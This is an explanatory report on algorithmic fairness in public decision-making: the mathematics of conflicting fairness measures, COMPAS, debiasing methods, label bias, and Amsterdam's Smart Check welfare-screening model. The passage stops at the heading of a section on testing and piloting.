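An equal false positive rate across groups protects honest individuals, because an applicant whose form is correct is equally likely to be flagged whichever group she belongs to.

Equal false discovery rates make a flag equally good evidence against a person from any group. If flags on men were wrong more often than flags on women, an official who knew this would have reason to take a flag on a man less seriously.

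The right choice also depends on how a decision affects people. In lending, the equivalent of equal flag rates is equal approval rates, which can harm the poorer group they seem to help. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, cite simulations by Liu, Dean and others in which equal approval rates gave many people in the disadvantaged group loans they could not repay. In a substantial number of runs, the harm from defaults outweighed the benefit of easier credit.

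Some ideas of fairness, such as treating similar people similarly, do not fit any of the four. A system can treat similar people in the same group differently even when all the group averages are equal. Jacobs and Wallach point out that people also disagree about who counts as similar.

### Why the measures conflict

The measures usually conflict when groups have different base rates, and a short derivation shows why. In a group of N people with base rate p, pN have the condition and (1 − p)N do not. TP is the number of people the system flags correctly, and FP is the number it flags wrongly. TPR is the true positive rate, FPR is the false positive rate, and FDR is the false discovery rate.

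1. The true positive rate is TPR = TP ÷ pN, so TP = pN × TPR.
2. The false discovery rate is FDR = FP ÷ (TP + FP), so FP ÷ TP = FDR ÷ (1 − FDR).
3. Multiplying the two gives FP = pN × TPR × FDR ÷ (1 − FDR).
4. The false positive rate is FPR = FP ÷ (1 − p)N. Dividing step 3 by (1 − p)N gives

**FPR = p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × TPR**

Chouldechova published this identity in a slightly different notation. In the earlier example of 100 applicants, p was 20%, FDR was 40% and TPR was 75%. The formula gives 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.75 = 12.5%, which matches the direct count.

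Suppose that a second group of 100 has 40 errors instead of 20, and that the system has the same FDR and TPR for both groups. In the second group, it catches 30 of the 40 errors and wrongly flags 20 of the 60 honest applicants, a false positive rate of 33%. An honest person in this group is more than two and a half times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in the first group, although a flag is equally reliable in both.

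The authority can equalise any two of FDR, TPR and FPR if it lets the third differ. For instance, it could give both groups the same FDR and FPR by catching a smaller share of the errors in the second group. All three can be equal only if the base rates are equal, the system never flags anyone wrongly, or it never catches anyone.

The identity explained a public argument about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both were right. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were recorded as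 reoffending, so a tool with equal false discovery rates had to have unequal error rates. The gap remained at a higher cut-off for "high risk" than the one ProPublica used, which some critics had called too low.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, without any cut-off. They started from three conditions:

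- Calibration: of the people in each group with a score of 0.3, 30% have the condition, and likewise for every other score.
- People who have the condition have the same average score in both groups. Call it x.
- People who do not have the condition have the same average score in both groups. Call it y.

If a system is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, p. If x is the average score of people in the group who have the condition and y is the average score of those who don't, then px + (1 − p)y = p. Rearranging gives y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x). Two groups with different base rates can have the same x and y only if x = 1 and y = 0, which means the system gives everyone who has the condition a score of 1 and everyone else 0.

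The three conditions are therefore compatible only when prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. With equal base rates, even a useless system that gives everyone the same score can meet them. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a system can come close to meeting all three only if it is close to one of these two cases. Because the theorem follows from arithmetic, it also applies to a panel of caseworkers who estimate risks by hand.

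Researchers have found ways to reduce the conflict. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* describes a method by Reich and Vijaykumar that gives calibrated scores and, once a cut-off is applied, decisions with equal error rates. This works only if the official applies the cut-off mechanically. Other designs let the software decide some cases and pass the rest to a person. If the two groups have equal base rates among the cases the software decides, it can meet all the fairness conditions for those cases, but the conflict remains across the full set.

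### Amsterdam's first model

Amsterdam developed a system to screen welfare applications, and Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained its results. The model was built to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy". It used 15 features, none of which explicitly recorded gender or ethnicity, and flagged every application that scored above 0.56. An investigator could then demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home, but a flag did not mean rejection. The first four rows of the table are the rates that Lighthouse Reports published for the city's original model. The last two are calculated from those four.

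| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Implied base rate | 47% | 60% |
| Implied true positive rate | 44% | 59% |

Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the proportion of applicants who should not have been flagged, and subtracting that proportion from 100% gives the base rate. For Dutch applicants, the proportion is 13.70 ÷ 25.86, or 53%, so the base rate is 47%.

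Both Dutch and non-Dutch applicants could use correct figures to argue that the same model treated them worse. Non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong had a 44% chance of being flagged, against 26% for Dutch applicants who had also done nothing wrong. But 40% of the flags on Dutch applicants were mistaken, against 33% for non-Dutch applicants, so the Dutch applicants could argue that the city was investigating them on weaker grounds.

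The identity shows that the gap in false positive rates came mostly from the difference in base rates. The non-Dutch false positive rate was 1.70 times the Dutch rate, and this difference alone accounts for a factor of 1.67. The non-Dutch group's lower false discovery rate narrowed the gap, but its higher true positive rate widened it by almost as much.

The comparison therefore depends almost entirely on base rates of 47% and 60%, which come from labels that may be wrong. The city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation, and Lighthouse Reports notes that caseworkers may have wrongly labelled non-Dutch applicants more often. If about one in five of the "investigation-worthy" labels on non-Dutch applicants were wrong, with the errors spread evenly over flagged and unflagged files, and the Dutch labels were all correct, the true base rates would be about equal. The non-Dutch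 false discovery rate would then be about 47% instead of 33%, and the argument that the model was harder on the Dutch would no longer hold.

The base rates in the training data are also far too high for the population. More than half of the training files had the label "investigation-worthy", while the city's older manual process flagged around 7% of beneficiaries.

Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share across groups, and retrained the model to do so before trying it on live applications. It cited the harm of being investigated without cause, and rejected the false discovery rate as too concerned with efficiency. But that harm is at least as good a reason to equalise the false positive rate, which gives different results. If the non-Dutch false positive share had fallen to the Dutch level of 13.70%, an honest non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged,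 against 26% for an honest Dutch applicant. This is because, according to the labels, a smaller proportion of non-Dutch applicants were honest, so the same share of mistakes would have fallen on fewer people. An advantage of the false positive share is that it can be measured without investigating unflagged applicants.

When base rates differ, the theorem rules out equality on every measure of bias at once, but it allows improvement on several. Lighthouse Reports overstates this when it writes that reducing bias by one measure will always increase it by another. If the city had cancelled a random fifth of the flags on non-Dutch applicants, their false positive rate would have fallen from 44% to 35% and their flag rate from 53% to 42%, both closer to the Dutch figures, while their false discovery rate stayed the same. However, the city would have caught fewer errors, and it would have had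 to use nationality openly in its decisions, which may be unlawful.

### Differences and ratios

After a city chooses a measure, it must decide whether to express the gap between groups as a difference or a ratio. Amsterdam's false positive shares differed by 4 percentage points. Expressed as a ratio, the same gap meant that non-Dutch applicants were 29% more likely to be investigated needlessly. Ferrara warns that a test based on either one can miss discrimination that the other would catch.

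Moon and Guha show how much the choice of measure matters when help is scarce. They used shelter data from a large North American city and supposed that the city housed families before single adults. Refugees benefited because they were more often in families. With homes for only 5% of the shelter population, 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of other people would get one. An official may find that gap of about one percentage point acceptable, while a homeless person who is not a refugee may notice that refugees have a 26% better chance. Reserving 70% of the homes for families and 30% for single adults would cut this advantage to 13%.

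The rule in the example does not mention refugees, so an authority that tested only whether the rule treated families and single adults as intended would miss the gap. Someone has to choose which groups to compare, and that choice can matter as much as the formula.

### Who should choose, and how

Sometimes a statute specifies which of the four rates should be equal, as when it requires an employer to hire from different groups in equal proportion. More often the law forbids discrimination without specifying a rate. An authority could try to infer its values from its past allocations, but these may reflect the prejudice it wants to remove.

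Buijsman and Veluwenkamp propose that an authority justify its choice of fairness measure in two steps. It first says which conception of fairness suits the setting, such as equality before the law in a court or access to services in health care, and explains what that conception is supposed to achieve. It then derives a measure from that conception. They object to publishing every measure and letting readers judge, because somebody still has to decide whether the results are acceptable, and for that they need to know which measure matters most. In Amsterdam, the city would have had to say in the first step whether it wanted to protect honest individuals or to spread a burden evenly over communities. Critics could then examine its argument, but two reasonable people could follow the procedure and end up with different measures.

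Consultation can involve the people who will live with the decision. *Mapping AI value alignment practices*, a summary from Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council of a review led by Adegboyega Ojo, finds that surveys are the most common way to identify shared public values. Experts in the reviewed literature recommend moving towards meetings where people hear other views and discuss trade-offs. Bozeman's respondents were inconsistent in applying values they claimed to share, so a survey question about fairness is unlikely to help an authority choose between two error rates. Ragnedda and Ruiu want affected communities to have a say over a system's objective before the system is deployed, because a later audit may only certify the wrong objective.

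People choosing a fairness rule need to know what is achievable. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) argues that a designer should map the possible combinations of performance and fairness before anyone imposes such a rule. In its experiments, the policies with the best trade-off between accuracy and equal treatment were often poor choices once the researchers counted the benefits to the people involved. The shape of the trade-off also depended on whether the aim was to make groups equal or to help the worst-off. A council that voted for "equal false positive rates" without seeing such a map might get a result that few of its members wanted.

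Once an authority has chosen, it can publish the choice. The SSHRC summary recommends that Canada add target values to its Algorithmic Impact Assessment, the questionnaire federal departments use to rate the risks of automated systems. It also suggests that departments publish "value scorecards" listing their measures, their targets and the known limits of each system. For a welfare-screening model, a scorecard could state that no nationality's false positive rate may exceed another's by more than a tenth, and that the city will estimate these rates from a random sample of unflagged applications. Outsiders could then check whether the city had met its target. The scorecard would be much less useful if the city promised only "fairness" or chose the target after seeing the results.

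### Can a measure settle a political disagreement?

Several scholars think the search for the right measure obscures a political question. *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness* argues that choosing a fairness measure means choosing between competing values, and that this choice should be settled through democratic communication. It recommends "accountability for reasonableness", a framework from debates about rationing health care. Under this framework, decision-makers publish their reasons and give people a way to challenge them.

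How strongly to correct for a group's disadvantage is a question of values. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) thinks that technical language has let advocates avoid an argument about redistribution that they would otherwise have to win in public. Equal error rates also leave other objections unanswered. If COMPAS had made equal errors for Black and white defendants, people could still have asked whether a state may jail someone for a crime that has not happened. Similarly, even with equal false positive rates, Amsterdam would still have to decide whether a 26% chance of needless investigation is acceptable for anyone.

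A measure can make a disagreement explicit even if it can't resolve it. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* treats the impossibility theorems as an opportunity to reconsider the setting in which a system operates, including whether the authority should predict risk at all. In Amsterdam, the figures turn a vague dispute about bias into narrower questions, such as whether the labels on non-Dutch applicants are right and whether an honest applicant's risk of being flagged matters more than the reliability of a flag. Evidence can help answer the first question, but the second needs a political decision, and people can at least see the drawbacks of each answer.

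That benefit depends on who can follow the argument. Jacobs and Wallach warn that when experts argue about values in mathematical terms, the debate becomes less accessible to the people affected. A welfare applicant is unlikely to have an opinion about false discovery rates, but may well have one about whether the city should investigate more honest people in her neighbourhood than in another.

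## How do debiasing methods work, and how well?

If an authority finds that its system fails the chosen fairness measure, it can change the past records used to train the system (pre-processing), the training itself (in-processing) or the decision cut-offs (post-processing).

### Changing the data

Reweighting, which Amsterdam used on its welfare model, keeps every past file but makes some count for more. A mistake on a file with weight 1.3 costs the model 1.3 times as much during training as a mistake on a file with weight 1. In the standard version, the weight depends only on the person's group, a, and the recorded label, y:

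**w(a, y) = P(a) × P(y) ÷ P(a, y)**

P(a) is the group's share of all files, P(y) is the share of files with that label, and P(a, y) is the share with both. The weight is above 1 when a combination of group and label is rarer than it would be if the two were unrelated.

Suppose the old files cover 600 people in group A and 400 in group B, and staff flagged 240 in each. The flag rates are 40% in A, 60% in B and 48% overall. Each flagged person in A gets a weight of 0.6 × 0.48 ÷ 0.24 = 1.2.

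| | Files | Weight | Weighted files |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, flagged | 240 | 1.2 | 288 |
| A, not flagged | 360 | 0.87 | 312 |
| B, flagged | 240 | 0.8 | 192 |
| B, not flagged | 160 | 1.3 | 208 |

The weighted flag rate is now 48% in both groups (288 ÷ 600 and 192 ÷ 400), but the trained model may still flag the groups at different rates. If the features predicted the labels perfectly, the model could fit every file regardless of its weight, and it would still flag 40% of A and 60% of B. The weights affect the model only when the features don't predict the labels perfectly. Ferrara notes that methods of this kind work with almost any model but often lack strong guarantees about how much they will reduce accuracy.

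Relabelling changes the recorded answers, whereas reweighting leaves them as they were. To reach 48% in both groups, an office would mark 48 unflagged people in A as flagged and clear 48 flagged people in B, usually choosing borderline cases. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, warn that the law may prohibit relabelling, because a court could see it as training on falsified data.

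### Changing the training

Ordinary training looks for the model h with the smallest loss, a number that grows with the model's mistakes on past files. Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, give the two standard ways of adding fairness to that search, which in simplified notation are:

- Constraint: minimise loss(h), subject to gap(h) ≤ t
- Penalty: minimise loss(h) + λ × gap(h)

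The gap could be the difference between two groups' false positive rates. The office chooses t, the largest gap it will accept, or λ (lambda), the penalty for a gap.

For example, suppose model X makes mistakes on 15% of files and has a gap of 20 percentage points, while model Y makes mistakes on 18% and has a gap of 5 points. A constraint that limits the gap to 10 points rules out X. With a penalty of λ times the gap, X scores 0.15 + 0.20λ and Y scores 0.18 + 0.05λ, so training selects Y, which has the lower score, whenever λ is above 0.2. An office that sets λ at 0.2 accepts one more mistake per hundred files for every five points off the gap. Choosing λ is a value judgement, though it may look like a technical setting.

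Another method, adversarial debiasing, trains a second model to predict each person's group from the first model's output and penalises the first model when the prediction is correct.

These methods can be hard to run. Jiang and Nachum explain that programmers usually have to replace the fairness measure with an approximation that the training procedure can handle. Training may then fail to settle on a solution, or produce a model that is fair on the old files but not on new ones. The office also needs access to the training process. Narla (2026) points out in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* that customers often lack this access because the vendor retrains the model on its own schedule.

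### Changing the cut-offs

Cut-off adjustment needs only the model's scores and each person's group, so a public body can apply it to software it has bought. To equalise flag rates, the public body moves each group's cut-off until the system flags the same share of each group.

Equalising error rates is harder, because each cut-off determines a group's true positive rate and false positive rate together. Suppose the system catches 80% of the errors in group A while wrongly flagging 20% of honest people, but catches only 70% of the errors in group B at the same false positive rate. No cut-off makes the system better at detecting errors in B, so the office can equalise the rates exactly only by making the system worse in A. For example, the office could ignore the scores of a randomly chosen sixth of A's applicants and flag a random fifth of those applicants. The true positive rate in A would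 then be 5/6 × 80% + 1/6 × 20% = 70%, and the false positive rate would stay at 20%.

A welfare office would have trouble defending a decision to flag someone at random. It can often avoid random decisions by accepting a small gap between groups. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) gives an example in which allowing a gap of 5 percentage points makes them unnecessary.

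The office also has to know every new applicant's group. Reweighting and constrained training use this information only for past cases, and the finished model can score new applicants without it. If the office guesses ethnicity from names or addresses, some people get the wrong cut-off. *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (2026) cites research by Awasthi and others that found that cut-off adjustment for equal error rates degrades rapidly when group information is unreliable.

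### What the law allows

If each ethnic group has its own cut-off, two applicants who both score 0.6 can get different decisions. Many equality laws may treat that as direct discrimination, even if the purpose is to correct a bias. Using ethnicity only in training is easier to defend, because the finished system applies one rule to everyone.

Withholding the protected characteristic from the finished model sometimes makes it less accurate or leaves a larger gap between groups. Jiang and Nachum tried to equalise groups' rates of favourable predictions on five datasets, with and without letting the model use the characteristic. On three datasets, withholding it made little difference. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, it raised the error rate from 35% to 43%. On census income data, it left a gap of 3.3 percentage points between groups' rates, instead of 0.4.

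An office may also need legal permission to hold the data. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added Article 4a to the EU's AI Act. The article, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, lets providers of high-risk systems "exceptionally process special categories of personal data" as far as strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. These categories include ethnic origin, religion and health, but not gender or age. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI* by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Even where the law permits using ethnicity to find and correct bias, equality law may still forbid different cut-offs for different ethnic groups.

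The permission applies only if anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. Synthetic data are artificial records with the same statistical patterns as real ones. Angelozzi and Arcolezi tested all three kinds of repair on synthetic data with noise added to protect privacy. The repairs partly restored the fairness lost to the noise, and cut-off adjustment gave the most stable results. This could make it harder for a provider to argue that it needs the real data. However, somebody must hold real records of ethnicity to generate synthetic ones that include it.

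### Which method works best?

Researchers proposed cut-off adjustment for equal error rates in 2016, and hundreds of later papers presented methods meant to improve on it. Cruz and Hardt tested whether they did by training 11,000 models on six datasets, the largest with 2.3 million records. Five of the datasets came from a US census survey, with tasks such as predicting income, employment or health insurance coverage. For each of these five, they trained 1,000 models using 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method, including training with no fairness method. They then measured each model's accuracy and the largest gap in error rates between any two of four racial groups.

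Earlier comparisons often required cut-off adjustment to remove the gap completely but allowed other methods to leave part of it, and some of those methods also had better underlying models. Cruz and Hardt therefore undid every model's fairness correction by choosing the group cut-offs that made it most accurate. They then took the most accurate model and adjusted its cut-offs to reach each level of fairness. On every dataset, the result matched or beat all the other models, within statistical error. In three of the five census tasks, the most accurate model had come from a fairness method, so such methods can improve the scores themselves.

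There is a mathematical reason to expect this result. If a model's scores are close to the best possible estimates of risk, adjusting its cut-offs is close to the best possible way to equalise error rates. Ferrara still says in a 2026 overview that constrained training typically achieves the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness. For tables of recorded facts, Cruz and Hardt's direct comparison is better evidence, but they did not test images or free text. Their census labels are survey answers about matters such as income, so the study doesn't cover labels that depend on a prejudiced official's judgement.

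In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) studied who gains and who loses from debiasing. They applied eight methods to 44 tasks built from five datasets and four kinds of model, and ran each combination 20 times. In 32 of the tasks, the data contained one privileged and one unprivileged group, which gave 256 pairings of task and method. The share of the unprivileged group receiving the favourable prediction, such as good credit, rose significantly in 64.1% of these pairings, and the privileged group's share fell significantly in 52.0%. Reweighting, for example, raised the unprivileged group's average share from 34.8% to 38.5% and lowered the privileged group's from 48.9% to 44.6%.

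Earlier studies of images and text had often found "levelling down", in which debiasing makes results worse for everyone and narrows the gap only because the better-off group loses more. Chen and colleagues found gains for the unprivileged group, but mostly alongside losses for the privileged group. They then applied one of the best methods to the unprivileged group alone. The privileged group kept its results, overall accuracy stayed about the same, and the share of all people with a favourable prediction was on average one percentage point higher than when the method was applied to everyone. A lender might accept more favourable decisions, but a council with only 40 housing places can't offer more. Treating the groups differently would also raise the question of direct discrimination again.

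Narla tested a popular cut-off tool, Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, in eight evaluations across fields such as criminal justice, lending, health and education. When the initial gap in flag rates was more than 20 percentage points, equalising the rates narrowed the gap in 9 of 14 cases. When the initial gap was less than 5 points, the tool widened it in 3 of 4 cases.

Most of the failures with large gaps came from the way Narla measured them. The COMPAS test data contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American, so a single prediction could determine the largest gap between groups. After Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people, the tool narrowed the gap in 13 of the 14 cases. The remaining failure disappeared when Narla chose the cut-offs on files that were not used to train the model. The advice to leave small gaps alone has much weaker support because it depends on four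 cases, two of them comparisons between types of agricultural business.

The lending results show that a repair can meet a fairness measure in a way no authority would want. One model predicted default for the poorest quarter of borrowers 2.8 times as often as for the richest. After the adjustment, the two rates were almost equal, but the model now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, up from under 4%, although only 20% of borrowers actually defaulted. Part of the rise may have had nothing to do with fairness, because the tool also replaced the usual cut-off with one that gives equal weight to catching defaulters and clearing everyone else. Someone who saw only the ratio between income groups would still have judged the repair a success.

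### When the population changes

A gap between groups can reopen even if nobody changes the software. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) treats fairness as a kind of stability, in which a system's overall rate of favourable predictions should stay the same when the mix of groups in the population changes. In the paper's example, a system gives favourable predictions to 80% of one group and 40% of another. If π is the second group's share of the population, the overall rate is 0.8 − 0.4π. This rate falls from 80% to 40% as π goes from 0 to 1, and this maximum change of 40 percentage points equals the gap between the groups.

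Taturyan and colleagues train a mixture of reweighted models to keep this change small across a range of population mixes, so an office doesn't need to know the future mix. The guarantee assumes that the groups change in size but the people within each group stay much the same.

Base rates within groups can change too. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that some fairness measures then stay constant while others drift, even though the system is the same. A group's flag rate is

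**flag rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR**

In the earlier example of 100 applicants, the base rate p was 20%, the true positive rate (TPR) 75% and the false positive rate (FPR) 12.5%, which gives a flag rate of 25%. Suppose the same figures hold for two groups, and the base rate in one of them then doubles to 40%. If the input data for people with errors and for people without errors in that group follow the same patterns as before, its TPR and FPR do not change, so the two groups still have equal error rates. But its flag rate rises to 37.5%, so the groups no longer have equal flag rates, and its false discovery rate falls from 40% to 20%.

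*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) reaches a matching result for methods that transform the features so that the groups look alike. If a method aligns the groups only as a whole, a change in base rates can separate them again. The groups stay aligned if the method aligns them separately among people with the condition and among people without it. But a recession may change what kinds of people make errors as well as how many do, and then none of these guarantees applies.

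### When the labels are wrong

Most of these methods equalise rates that depend on the recorded labels, so they carry over any mistakes in those labels. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, including 100 who made an error. Investigators labelled everyone in A correctly but wrongly recorded 50 people in B as having made errors. A model trained on these labels might produce the following flags.

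| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on real errors | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Flags on honest people with a wrong label | – | 40 of 50 |
| Flags on honest people with a correct label | 90 of 900 | 85 of 850 |
| Recorded true positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| Recorded false positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Actual false positive rate | 10% | 14% |

Measured against the labels, this model treats the groups equally, so a developer would see nothing to fix. In reality, it flags 125 of the 900 honest people in B, compared with 90 of the 900 in A.

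Wrong labels can also mislead anyone comparing methods. *ABCFair* (2024) used a dataset with both biased and unbiased labels. Among models trained on the biased labels, the fairer ones were less accurate when tested on biased labels, as developers usually expect, but more accurate when tested on unbiased labels. The methods that seemed to offer the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the biased labels also did worse on the unbiased ones, so ranking methods using biased records may nearly reverse the correct order.

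A related problem arises when an office fills in missing labels with predictions. Valdrighi and colleagues show that a debiasing method can reduce the gap in the filled-in data while the true gap stays the same. Under the conditions they give, keeping the true gap below 10 percentage points requires a calculated gap below 5 and limits on the prediction errors among people the system rejected, whose real outcomes nobody knows.

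### Recovering the right rule

Under certain assumptions, a fairness method can undo the damage from wrong labels. Blum and Stangl (2019) prove this in *Recovering from Biased Data* for a setting where group A's records are accurate and group B's are biased. The positive label is the favourable one, such as "repaid the loan". In each group, the best possible rule separates likely repayers from likely defaulters. Blum and Stangl assume that this rule accepts the same share of both groups, and that in both groups it is wrong about the same fraction, η (eta), of the people it accepts and of those it rejects. The two groups therefore have equal base rates, meaning that the same share of each group repays.

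The records on B can then become biased in three ways. Repayers remain in the data with probability β₊, and defaulters with probability β₋. Each remaining repayer gets the wrong label, "defaulted", with probability ν (nu). Let r be group B's share of the population. The theorem says that training recovers the best possible rule, despite the wrong labels, if it minimises recorded mistakes while keeping recorded true positive rates equal, provided that

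(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

and

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0.

For example, suppose B is a quarter of the population, η is 20%, no files are missing, and 40% of B's repayers have the wrong label. Among the people in B whom the best rule would accept, 80% repay, but only 80% × 60% = 48% are recorded as repaying. Since that is less than half, ordinary training minimizes recorded mistakes by rejecting everyone in B. The two expressions equal 0.44 and 0.64, so the theorem applies and the constraint restores the correct rule.

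It works because the wrong labels fall on repayers at random. The best rule therefore still accepts the same proportion of recorded repayers in both groups, which keeps the recorded true positive rates equal. A model that rejected everyone in B would have to reject everyone in A too to keep those rates equal, and it would then make many errors on A's accurate records.

The choice of repair matters a great deal, as Blum and Stangl's results show.

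| Repair | Repayers missing from B's records | Repayers in B mislabelled | Both, and defaulters may be missing too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal true positive rates | Recovers, under conditions | Recovers, under conditions | Recovers, under conditions |
| Equalized odds | Recovers, under conditions | Fails | Fails |
| Reweighting B's repayers | Recovers | Recovers | Fails |

Equalized odds fails when repayers in group B are mislabelled as defaulters. The correct rule accepts them, but they count as false positives in the records. The rule then seems to have a higher false positive rate in B, so the constraint excludes it.

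The reweighting in the table increases the weight of B's recorded repayers until their ratio to recorded defaulters matches A's. If half of A repays and wrong labels reduce B's recorded share of repayers to 30%, each recorded repayer in B gets a weight of 70 ÷ 30 = 2.33. This can fail when two kinds of bias cancel out in the totals. Suppose B has 200 repayers and 600 defaulters, but 400 of the defaulters are missing from the records and half the repayers are wrongly labelled as defaulters. The records then show 100 repayers among 400 people, or 25%. If A's share is also 25%, reweighting changes nothing, even though half of B's repayers are mislabelled.

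Sharma and Deshpande (2023) strengthened the theorem in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* They proved that the two conditions are necessary as well as sufficient in Blum and Stangl's setting, and that they are still sufficient if some people are harder to predict than others, within a limit. They also worked out when equal flag rates can recover the right rule. Blum and Stangl had given only an example where this fails.

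Jiang and Nachum start from a different assumption. They suppose that the true labels are fair by the chosen measure, and that the people who made the records stayed as close to the truth as their bias allowed. It follows that

**y_true(y | x) ∝ y_bias(y | x) × exp(Σ λₖcₖ(x, y))**

Here y_bias is the probability that a person with features x has label y in the records, and y_true is the same probability without bias. Each cₖ expresses a fairness requirement, and λₖ is the strength of the correction. Training on the recorded labels with weights based on the exponential term is mathematically equivalent to training on the true labels, though with a slightly different mix of people. Nobody knows the λₖ in advance, so the method trains a model, measures how far it is from meeting the fairness requirements, adjusts the weights and repeats.

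Jiang and Nachum tested this on images of handwritten digits, after changing the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2". They measured accuracy against the true labels:

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the altered labels | 88.18% |
| Cut-off adjustment | 89.79% |
| Constrained training | 94.05% |
| Jiang and Nachum's reweighting | 96.16% |
| Ordinary training on the true labels | 97.85% |

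Cut-off adjustment, which worked best on Cruz and Hardt's census data, recovered little of the lost accuracy here. The repair methods also used information that a public office would lack, because the researchers required the models to predict "2" for 10% of images, which was the true rate.

### Why the assumptions are hard to check

The assumption that base rates are equal is the hardest to do without. If the records show 50% repayers in group A and 30% in group B, 40% of B's repayers may be mislabelled, or B may really repay less often. A method that assumes equal base rates treats even a real difference as prejudice. Blum and Stangl acknowledge that the assumption may be unrealistic in some settings, but cite evidence that it holds in others, such as offences that groups commit at similar rates despite very different arrest rates.

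Jiang and Nachum's results on US crime data show why it is hard to tell how well a debiasing method works. The task was to predict which communities have high crime rates. Their method reduced the gap in flag rates from 0.42 to 0.01, but the error rate, measured against the recorded labels, rose from 12% to 30%. If those labels are right, the method made the predictions far worse, but if they are biased in the way the method assumes, many of the new "errors" are corrections. The dataset contains no true labels to check which is the case.

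Blum and Stangl also assume that the wrong labels fall at random among B's repayers and that A's labels are right. Prejudice in an office is unlikely to be that random. An investigator may be harsh only towards self-employed people in B, or only when a form contains spelling mistakes. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) notes that reweighting depends on such assumptions about how people assigned the labels, and proposes changing the features instead. The usual numerical summaries of an applicant's written file can reveal gender even after developers remove explicit references to it, so the paper replaces them with features based on a rubric.

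An office can test some of these assumptions by having experienced staff examine a random sample of old files, including cases it never investigated, without telling them the person's group or the original finding. A large enough sample would show whether the wrong labels were concentrated among certain people, such as the self-employed. If they were, Blum and Stangl's theorem would not apply.

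## What happens when a tested system meets live cases?

A test on old files can show that a repair has narrowed a gap, but the authority also needs to know how the repaired system performs on new applicants. Amsterdam's attempt to screen welfare applications is unusually well documented in both testing and live use. The city tested its system for bias, repaired it, ran it on real applicants and then let journalists examine the results.

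### What Amsterdam wanted

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and can refer doubtful ones to the city's investigators, which may delay the applicant's money. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to figures from a city policy adviser in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a system to take over caseworkers' initial review of applications. Lighthouse Reports, drawing on the city's internal documents, lists the aims as investigating fewer applicants, rejecting a higher share of those investigated, avoiding bias against vulnerable groups and outperforming the caseworkers. The city also expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

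The model was an "explainable boosting machine" trained on 3,400 past investigations. This type of model adds up separate contributions from its features, so staff can see how much each one raised a score. The 15 features included the applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of recorded addresses. The developers tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

The model predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy", which was a looser target than the city's aim. An investigation can end in a rejection, a smaller benefit or a request to correct paperwork, so a model could get better at finding investigation-worthy applications without raising the share of rejections. The city tested fairness using the false positive share.

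### The citizens who objected

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council did not. The council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other citizens, advised the city on welfare. City staff presented the plan to the council in late 2021 and met with it twice more. In March 2022 the council asked the city to stop, arguing that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights. It wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's data to find them was disproportionate.

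The city responded by removing year of birth and some other features, then continued the project. openresearch.amsterdam, a city website, credits the council with a "crucial role" in the development phase. The council did play that role in shaping the list of features, but its main objection was to the project itself, which no change to the features could resolve.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected to the later repair on related grounds. He warned that removing bias against migrants as a whole would not guarantee fair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular postcodes, and that biases against these smaller groups would be hard to detect.

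### Test, repair and pilot

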